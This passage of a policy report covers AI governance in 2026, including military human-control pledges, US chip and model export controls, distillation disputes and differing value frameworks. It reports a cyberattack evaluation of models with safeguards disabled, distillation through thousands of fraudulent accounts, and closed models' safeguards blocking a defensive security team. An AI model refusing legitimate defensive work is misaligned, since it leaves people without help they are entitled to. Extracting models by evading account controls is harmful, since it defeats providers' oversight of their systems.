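| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Two presidents, with no written text | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent |

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That fits the idea that a phrase loses support as it becomes more specific. It isn't clear evidence, though, because delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly.

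Britain and France signed in A Coruña two months after voting against the nuclear resolution. They seem willing to accept general principles about people and weapons, but less willing to let a majority of non-nuclear states apply them to their nuclear forces. The American record is harder to explain as a principled objection to the UN. The simplest explanation is that the Trump administration dislikes written commitments on military AI in most forums, though it did join the consensus on the CCW experts' report in September.

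### Do such statements do any good?

Xiao Qian, another Chinese contributor to Sisson's collection, calls the Biden-Xi promise a valuable precedent because it shows that two rivals can agree on a matter of survival despite their security concerns. The General Assembly cited the promise a year later and urged other states to make similar declarations. Mennesson and Harjani hope the Assembly's own resolution will likewise serve as a reference point for later talks.

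The sceptics worry about what happens in the meantime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Argüello (2026) argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that high-level principles are not enough. Argüello would rather states agreed on shared terms, set up channels for reporting incidents and practised together how to respond when a system fails.

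It is hard to find anything a government has changed because of these statements. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Nothing Bessent described would obviously require Hegseth to change them. National law could do more, because it can bind an army whatever its rival does. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

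A promise that requires a state to give up nothing today can still be useful later. A government might one day fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, and consider letting a machine retaliate for them. That would plainly conflict with the Biden-Xi statement, which officials who opposed the idea could cite. It is much less clear what the Shenzhen understanding would rule out in a crisis, so it probably offers less protection.

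Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also contributed to Sisson's collection, suggests adding promises about as specific as the nuclear one. The United States and China could pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. They could also pledge to require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a foreign aircraft. Neither side could see whether a person or software had decided to fire. But a government that had made this pledge could not blame a shooting on faulty software without admitting it had broken its word, which would give it a reason to keep people in charge.

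The same pledge could make a real malfunction more dangerous, because the other side would have more reason to assume the attack was deliberate. Kahl also wants the two countries to agree in advance on how to communicate when an AI system does something its owner did not intend.

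## Why have chip export controls not become a shared rule?

The United States and China can both endorse human control because the phrase commits neither of them to much, but they could hardly both endorse American export controls on AI chips, which exist to hold China back. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the controls, described its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and to make advanced chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. A government that fears what its rival would do with the chips would understandably want this, but China has no reason to agree to it.

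China's refusal is therefore easy to explain. It is more surprising that American allies have not adopted a common rule either, and that the United States has changed its own rule so often.

### Four years of changing rules

According to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, along with machines for making advanced chips. The first rules relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing that connection without reducing computing power. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the United States switched a year later to performance density, which is roughly computing power per square millimetre of chip. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from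 getting chips through intermediaries. In December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies the same day that using certain Ascend chips, made by China's Huawei, could break American law.

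That September the bureau extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by one already on it. The change could have affected tens of thousands of companies, and China's commerce ministry called it "extremely malicious", according to *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). About six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, the bureau suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

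The sharpest reversal began in December 2025, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an improved H100 that is still a generation or more behind Nvidia's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples of each shipment. Other conditions covered military use and unauthorised access, but none covered the safety of the models that Chinese companies would train. The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

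Then Beijing delayed the chips. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Most of each buyer's allowance reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). But the American rule favoured only buyers in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. Together these conditions left Chinese companies few places to use the chips.

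Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong by November. Running together at full speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Several large Chinese companies had received around 10,000 chips each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why.

### The rule on rented chips

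Chinese companies that could not import chips could often rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of the new capacity served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

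Washington acted on this 22 months later, with the rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence to provide more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26, so suppliers without a licence can support small projects but not the training of a frontier model.

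A company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. The National Law Review explains that the rule counts sites together if they share work. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Software that recommends products or videos is exempt.

The rule came during a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China and criticism from Congress. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting, and quotes a Chinese scholar who saw a power struggle between departments. Global Times is state-run and had an interest in this explanation, but it fits the reversals of the previous two years. It is hard for other states to agree on a common rule with a government that is still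 divided over what to sell.

### China's own controls

China retaliated against the chip rules in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share of the world's rare earth mining at about 60%, of processing at 90% and of permanent magnets at 94%. China has suspended its newer controls on rare earths, battery materials and batteries until 10 January 2027.

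Like the American chip controls, China's mineral restrictions are a weak basis for agreement, because Washington will not endorse a restriction aimed at American factories, however carefully Beijing drafts it. They do give China leverage, because each side can now interrupt the supply of something the other needs.

China's other response is to make its own chips. Holding back H200s hurts companies that need compute today, but it guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, and James reports that domestic chips were already taking over the market by August. Foreign chips are also worth less than their speed suggests if Washington can cut off the supply at short notice. The Chinese regulator's suspicions about back doors in Nvidia's H20 were another reason to prefer domestic chips.

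### Why allies keep separate rules

Export controls on a product with several suppliers work only if all the suppliers take part. Suppose American and Japanese companies make similar machines for etching chips. If only the American companies stop selling to China, the Japanese companies can fill the orders. The Americans lose the business and China still gets the machines, so each supplier country would like the others to restrict sales first.

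Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on chips, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China by refusing export licences. Allies have mostly argued about older machines, which Chinese factories still buy in large numbers. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Japanese toolmakers also depend heavily on Chinese customers.

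American companies lose sales too, but for now they can bear the loss more easily. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not suffer because it has a backlog of orders from other customers. A toolmaker that cannot readily replace its Chinese customers cannot expect other orders to protect its revenue in the same way.

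The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated their controls, but each country keeps its own list and decides on its own licences. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says that Washington worked with the other two on the controls of October 2022, and Mondaq interprets the addition of some machines in 2023 as an attempt to match Dutch and Japanese limits. Where persuasion fails, Washington can use a foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for goods made abroad with American technology. The rule often achieves the same result as a treaty, but it is imposed on allies without giving them a vote.

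Russia can block a common list in the Wassenaar Arrangement, because the 42 members, which also include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, decide by consensus. Russia has a strong reason to block a stricter list, since it is itself a target of the chip controls. China is not a member. Even without Russia, a control openly aimed at China would be hard to reconcile with the founding text, which says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

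### What Pax Silica adds

The United States has therefore built a smaller group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI. It chose members largely for what they can contribute, such as Japan's chip industry or Australia's minerals. The Atlantic Council considers the group more transactional than Biden-era coalitions and notes that at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

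The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 commits ten of the members to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Because of the word "respective", this phrase does not require Japan or India to adopt the American list. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects from supply chains to security. Mint reports that members also plan a joint list of technologies that need protection. That list would be a real step towards a common rule if members attached licensing duties to it.

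The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, were not among the ten signatories. Mint expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later. Even with them, the declaration would do more to help members enforce their existing controls than to settle what to control.

Membership gave three signatories little protection from American chip controls. The American rule released the day after the signing requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Holland & Knight says that it imposes a similar requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, and that Israeli chip designers cannot get one of the two kinds of status that would spare them disruption. Washington had reason to act, since it suspects that some chips sent to Singapore end up in China. It also said that it might punish countries that tolerate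 evasion. But partners that can face new restrictions so suddenly will want to keep some freedom to act on their own.

### Have the controls worked?

If chip export controls were meant to keep most of the world's compute out of China, they have probably helped a good deal. China's share is just over 5%, or roughly 8% with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips included. These chips matter a lot to China, but even with them it has about a ninth of the compute held by the five largest American owners.

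There is also evidence that Chinese developers have used chips they were not supposed to buy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of this. The patterns would not show where the chips were, so a company might have smuggled Blackwells into China or rented them in Malaysia before the November rule.

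The effect on models is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. One rough check uses Ho's best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute would need about 11 months to match any given model. That is longer than the lag ChinaTalk estimates, but close to the 13 to 14 months it estimates for a China that could not follow American laboratories closely. Copying and learning from others may therefore make up for much of the shortage. The 11-month figure could be close to ChinaTalk's by coincidence, since companies also use their chips to serve customers.

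The gap is wider on tests of particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

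Supporters of the controls can reasonably say that this gap is worth having when models can break into networks. Critics can reply that Kimi K3 completed the attack once and that anyone can download the model. Both are right, and the controls seem better suited to gaining months than to keeping a dangerous ability out of China for good.

### From chips to the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls directly to AI models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*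 (2026).

The legal basis for the controls was shaky. The department had said in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

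Other governments share the concern behind the letter, since China and Britain would want cyberattacks with these models no more than the United States would. In principle, they could all have adopted a common rule about how secure a model must be before release. The letter instead restricted access by nationality, so on paper a hospital in Britain needed a licence to use the models for defence, even though a criminal with an American passport could use them without one.

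Allies noticed how quickly they could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies, and they advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best open-weight models now come mainly from China, so if American restrictions push allies towards them, the United States will have weakened its own coalition.

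The other dispute over models concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the practice the core of these companies' strategy and says that they hid behind networks of resellers. Anthropic has separately alleged that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

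The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error does not clear the companies, but it is a reason to examine the underlying evidence before accepting that distillation was the core of their work.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* supports a more modest version of this claim. Its review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had become routine in industry and that Beijing encouraged it. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

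American and Chinese officials had discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitment. That leaves a small opening for a shared rule, if the two governments can agree on when copying a model's answers becomes theft. They have not done so, and in September Bessent threatened sanctions while the Chinese embassy called the accusation an attack on China's progress. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That could protect the companies' business, but a Chinese model trained on altered answers might be less reliable, which could add to concerns about unsafe Chinese AI.

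### Something to trade?

Some supporters of chip controls think Washington could offer to relax them if China accepted limits on AI. The suspension of the ownership rule in November 2025 shows that the two governments do bargain over export controls, but that bargaining has been about trade and minerals. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety when they met in May 2026, but the US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

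The H200 sales came closest to the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which a leader shares older technology with a laggard if the laggard stops racing. Washington offered the older technology without asking China to stop anything, and Beijing limited how much its companies could buy. One reason for the limits, which the model leaves out, is that a laggard that relies on the leader's technology may never build its own industry.

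Rented access to the newest chips might be worth more to China. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". An agreement would also be easier to enforce with rented chips than with exported ones, because a supplier can cut off a customer who breaks it but cannot take back a chip that is already in China.

The longer the United States waits to trade away its chip export controls, the less China may offer in return. Suppose Chinese factories supply one unit of compute a year and free trade would add three. Lifting the controls would then quadruple China's supply. If Chinese output grew to six units, the same three would increase supply by only half. American chips keep improving, so the amount that trade would add may also grow, but a government that plans to exchange the controls for safety concessions has some reason to hurry.

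The United States would also have to say what it wants from China. The American rules set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted, and after so many reversals a Chinese negotiator might expect a U.S. concession to last about a year. Restrictions without such conditions can still slow a rival, but they give it no reason to accept limits on its own models.

### Or a reason not to trust?

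The opposite claim is that the controls destroy the trust a safety agreement needs. China's commerce ministry said the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Yet the controls have not destroyed relations so far, and the two sides have kept talking. In September, within weeks of the distillation accusations, they set up the channel for AI incidents. This was a modest success, since VOA (2026) reported in November that the channel was not yet operational. Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out and agreed, though vaguely, on human involvement in military decisions.

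But these agreements required very little trust, and a cap would require much more. Controls meant to impair a whole industry suggest to Beijing that Washington would rather win than accept mutual restraint. China would then have less reason to believe an American promise to slow down, even if the two governments were on friendly terms. American officials can draw the same conclusion about Beijing from covert distillation and smuggling.

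Both claims are therefore partly right, and which one holds depends mostly on how Washington uses the controls. Tying them to a condition that China could meet would make an agreement more attractive, but if they last whatever China does, Beijing would conclude that it gains nothing from restraint.

### What would bring China in?

No government has offered China a compute agreement that it could join as an equal. The American rules would have to change a lot to become such an agreement.

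| | American rules in late 2026 | A rule that China could join |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Companies from China and other listed countries | Anyone whose computing passes an agreed size |
| Who tests exported chips | An independent American laboratory | A laboratory that both governments accept |
| Who sees the records | The US government | Both governments, or an office they share |
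| What ends the restriction | No stated condition | Joining and complying |
| How supply stops | One government decides, sometimes within days | Both follow an agreed procedure after a violation |

The first row would be the hardest for the United States. American companies own most of the world's compute, so they would make most of the declarations and need most of the permissions. In return, the United States would learn where China's large clusters are, including some that smugglers now supply. China would have to let outsiders count the chips its factories make, which would expose the industry it is trying to protect.

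Secure supply would probably matter more to Beijing than a large first delivery, and after the events of June, a promise alone would not provide it. The two countries could instead rely on their ability to cut off supplies the other needs. China might rent frontier chips in a third country, which could switch them off after a violation. In return, China would keep its right to restrict magnet exports if Washington cut off the chips without cause. This would work only while each side still needed what the other sells, and both are spending heavily to end that need.

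Many American officials would think such a deal unwise even if China kept to it. The controls already restrict Chinese compute without inspections or Beijing's consent, and any extra chips would also help Chinese companies and, eventually, the Chinese army. Someone who thinks a lead of some months could be decisive should want to keep the controls. The case for a deal is stronger for people who expect China to make enough of its own chips within a few years, because Washington would then lose the lead without having gained any way to see what China was building.

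States could start smaller, with the companies that rent out computing power. The November rule already requires suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia gave those figures to both the United States and China, each would have a partial count of the computing power the other rents, without either having to admit a foreign inspector.

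## Why do values divide states that share some of the risks?

Two governments with very different politics can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre and get the same number. They are unlikely to agree on how a chatbot should answer a question about a banned protest, because they would first have to agree on what people are entitled to know. Yet an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, or a model that escaped control, would hurt both of them whatever they believe. Differences in values clearly prevent common rules on political speech, but it is less obvious why they should also prevent rules against shared dangers.

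### What the texts require

The only binding treaty on AI and values comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 but still has too few ratifications to take effect.

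China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published a non-binding set of principles, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), eleven months earlier. The principles put equal emphasis on development and security. A longer extract in Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* also calls for respect for other countries' sovereignty, laws and policies. The United States has issued no comparable international principles since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, so its position has to be inferred from orders, votes and speeches.

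| Subject | Council of Europe convention | China's initiative | US policy since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Secure, controllable and fair AI, with respect for each country's laws | American leadership, with few new rules for companies |
| Who may take part | States that "share the same values" | All states equally, whatever their "social system" | Partners with something to contribute, such as chips, minerals or money |
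| Political speech | Parties protect access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely | Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or disrupt social order | Models that the government buys must be free of ideological bias |
| Discrimination | Parties apply a principle of non-discrimination | Developers should avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | The government regards some measures against bias as ideological |
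| World institution | Only regular meetings of the parties | Talks at the UN on creating one | Opposed |

The European and Chinese texts overlap more than their reputations suggest. According to Global Times, the Chinese initiative also calls for personal privacy, data security and a system for testing AI by level of risk. European officials could accept most of that.

They would find it harder to accept China's view of who belongs. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes the initiative's opposition to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups". A convention that invites states because they share certain values deliberately draws such a line. China's clause also objects to groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which served a more immediate interest. Beijing released the initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened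 its chip controls.

The European convention and the Chinese initiative both oppose manipulation, but their clauses on speech could lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose an opposition party uses a chatbot to write thousands of messages urging people to join a lawful strike. A court applying the convention might see this as participation in public debate, or might worry that fake accounts were distorting that debate. A government applying the initiative could call the same messages a disruption of social order. The general principles in the two texts don't establish how the two governments would settle this case together.

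### Rules about what a model may say

China's domestic rules are much more specific than its international initiative. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Their services must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the national image or undermines national unity. The rules also forbid discrimination and require measures to protect privacy, so they go beyond censorship.

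A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 turns such values into a test. A company prepares one set of questions its model should refuse and another it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all questions about politics.

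Trump's order of July 2025 against what he called "woke AI" is much narrower. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. Companies can still sell other models to the public. But neutrality is hard to define, and developers want to please the government that judges it because the government is also a large customer.

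A model that accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could break the Chinese rule, and one that refuses to could fail the American test of truthfulness. No compromise wording of the answer would satisfy both. But the two countries do not need the same answer, because a company can offer different versions of a model in different markets, and China's rule does not apply to models offered only abroad. The conflict becomes unavoidable only if a treaty tries to set a common standard for political content. A cap on training or a ban on helping people make biological weapons would not need such a standard.

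### How the European convention passed

The Strasbourg treaty negotiations are a useful test of how much shared values can achieve, because China was absent and nearly everyone present claimed to support human rights and democracy. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews with participants, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Biden administration saw the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and as a tool in the contest with China.

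The states negotiating the convention still disagreed about regulating companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how the published drafts changed. The first drafts covered AI activities by public and private actors and gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft removed the direct regulation of companies and most of those rights.

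The dispute was sharpest at a meeting on 23 to 26 January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign the treaty if it applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They wanted each state to choose whether to include its companies, while the EU wanted companies included unless a state opted out. During the meeting SIIA, an American software industry association, wrote to the Secretary of State to oppose binding standards for industry, warning in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) that they would jeopardise America's "political and economic leadership".

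National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* concludes that the American version won. The final treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. States must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but they can do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova notes that the official explanatory report allows these measures to be voluntary. If a bank uses AI to reject loan applications, one state might apply the treaty's principles to the bank while another relies on an industry code.

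The security exemptions were less of an American victory. The Commission itself had asked for exemptions for national security, defence, law enforcement and research, according to the National Law Review. The treaty leaves out national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet in use. Parties also do not have to apply it to AI that protects their national security, although that AI must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. A police force might therefore have to follow the treaty when using face recognition to find shoplifters, while an intelligence agency using the same software for national security might not.

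European governments could accept weak wording partly because they had stronger rules at home. Hoxtell explains that complying with the EU's AI Act would satisfy their obligations under the convention, so they gave up little by accepting a flexible treaty, which might attract more members. The United States had no such law and didn't want a treaty to set rules before Congress did. Stoyanova argues that general principles are not necessarily weak, because courts can use them to interpret human rights law, but this will take years and depends on states joining.

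Few have joined the treaty so far. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In late October, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, still listed only the EU's ratification. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no more in early November. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still missing. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified.

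The EU and Norway have promised to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. States that agree about human rights can write a treaty together, but these states did so by letting each government decide how far to bind its companies and by excluding most of their security services' work.

### From Paris to New York

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, five months after signing the convention, the United States refused to sign a much weaker text, a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain did not sign it either, but about 60 countries, including China, endorsed it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning to the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Vance also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias.

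Britain's government gave a different reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The other country had objected to regulation. Neither said that it rejected inclusion as a goal, so their shared refusal is poor evidence that they share the same values.

The organisers of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 avoided a repeat by asking states for less. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI and making it trustworthy. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could endorse the declaration because it imposed no rules on the country. States have adopted UN resolutions on AI without a vote for much the same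 reason.

Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he called proposals for international control of AI a "globalist scheme". Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he defended nations' right to remain sovereign. China also appeals to sovereignty, but it supports creating an international institution that would respect each country's laws. Trump treats such an institution as a threat to sovereignty.

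Before the speech, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported them, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. The split was between the two countries that lead in AI and countries that mostly buy it from them. If political values decided who wants binding rules, the United States should have been closer to Europe than to China.

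Two days later Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with the remarks of Xi Jinping, who stood beside Trump at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's language was closer to what most speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. But it required no concession from China, and the two governments were then discussing a modest proposal to notify each other of AI incidents.

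### What developing countries want

Pakistan wanted people to keep control of AI, but its foreign minister warned at the Security Council that governments should not turn safety measures into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few leading companies over open models.

The second worry is about costs as well as politics. Suppose every new model needs safety tests that cost $5 million. That adds half a percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but it makes a $1 million model six times as expensive. A company in Lagos developing the smaller model would have good reason to suspect that the rule protects its American competitors, even if the regulators who wrote it cared only about safety. Exempting small models would help, although some small models may be dangerous.

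Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when his team tried to defend its systems in the July break-in, the safeguards on closed American models blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model from China. A hospital or a ministry in a poor country could have the same problem. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his company depends on open models, but the incident is still a fair example of how a restriction meant to stop attackers can also stop defenders.

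China has offered these countries the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

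The founders have different political systems. They include Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, and Laos and Cuba, which each have one legal party. Arab48 counts ten African and twelve Asian states among them, along with Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No major Western democracy joined. The founders' most obvious similarity is that nearly all of them depend on frontier models and chips made by others.

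The organisation also makes China's objection to exclusive groups look less consistent. In its 2023 initiative, China supported talks within the UN on creating an institution, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the new body as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing anyway and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. An open invitation to join would partly answer the objection, though China would still have an advantage as host and the member with by far the strongest AI industry.

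So far the concrete benefits are small. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Even if the places went only to the other 28 founders, each would get about 36 a year. Access to models and computing would matter much more, but China's open-weight models are already available to countries that don't join.

The United States' partners in Pax Silica also want technology and investment. Chatham House observes that the group openly relies on shared interests instead of democratic solidarity. A developing country can therefore deal with both sides without choosing between their values. It would lose that freedom if either side made access to its AI conditional on leaving the other.

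These countries have less reason to oppose safety rules than their criticism of Western proposals might suggest. An AI-assisted epidemic would hurt them too, and they would probably face it with weaker hospitals. A proposal that combined limits on dangerous uses with guaranteed access to safe ones would meet Pakistan's stated objection. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty included a similar exchange, but nobody has yet offered developing countries one for frontier AI.

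### Do models have their makers' politics?

A country that imports a model may also import political judgments. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3%.

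The gap between Chinese and American models persisted in English, which is some evidence that developers' choices or state rules, not just censored Chinese training data, caused it. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. The study used models now several generations old, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for current models, but the Chinese rules that could explain the gap are still in force.

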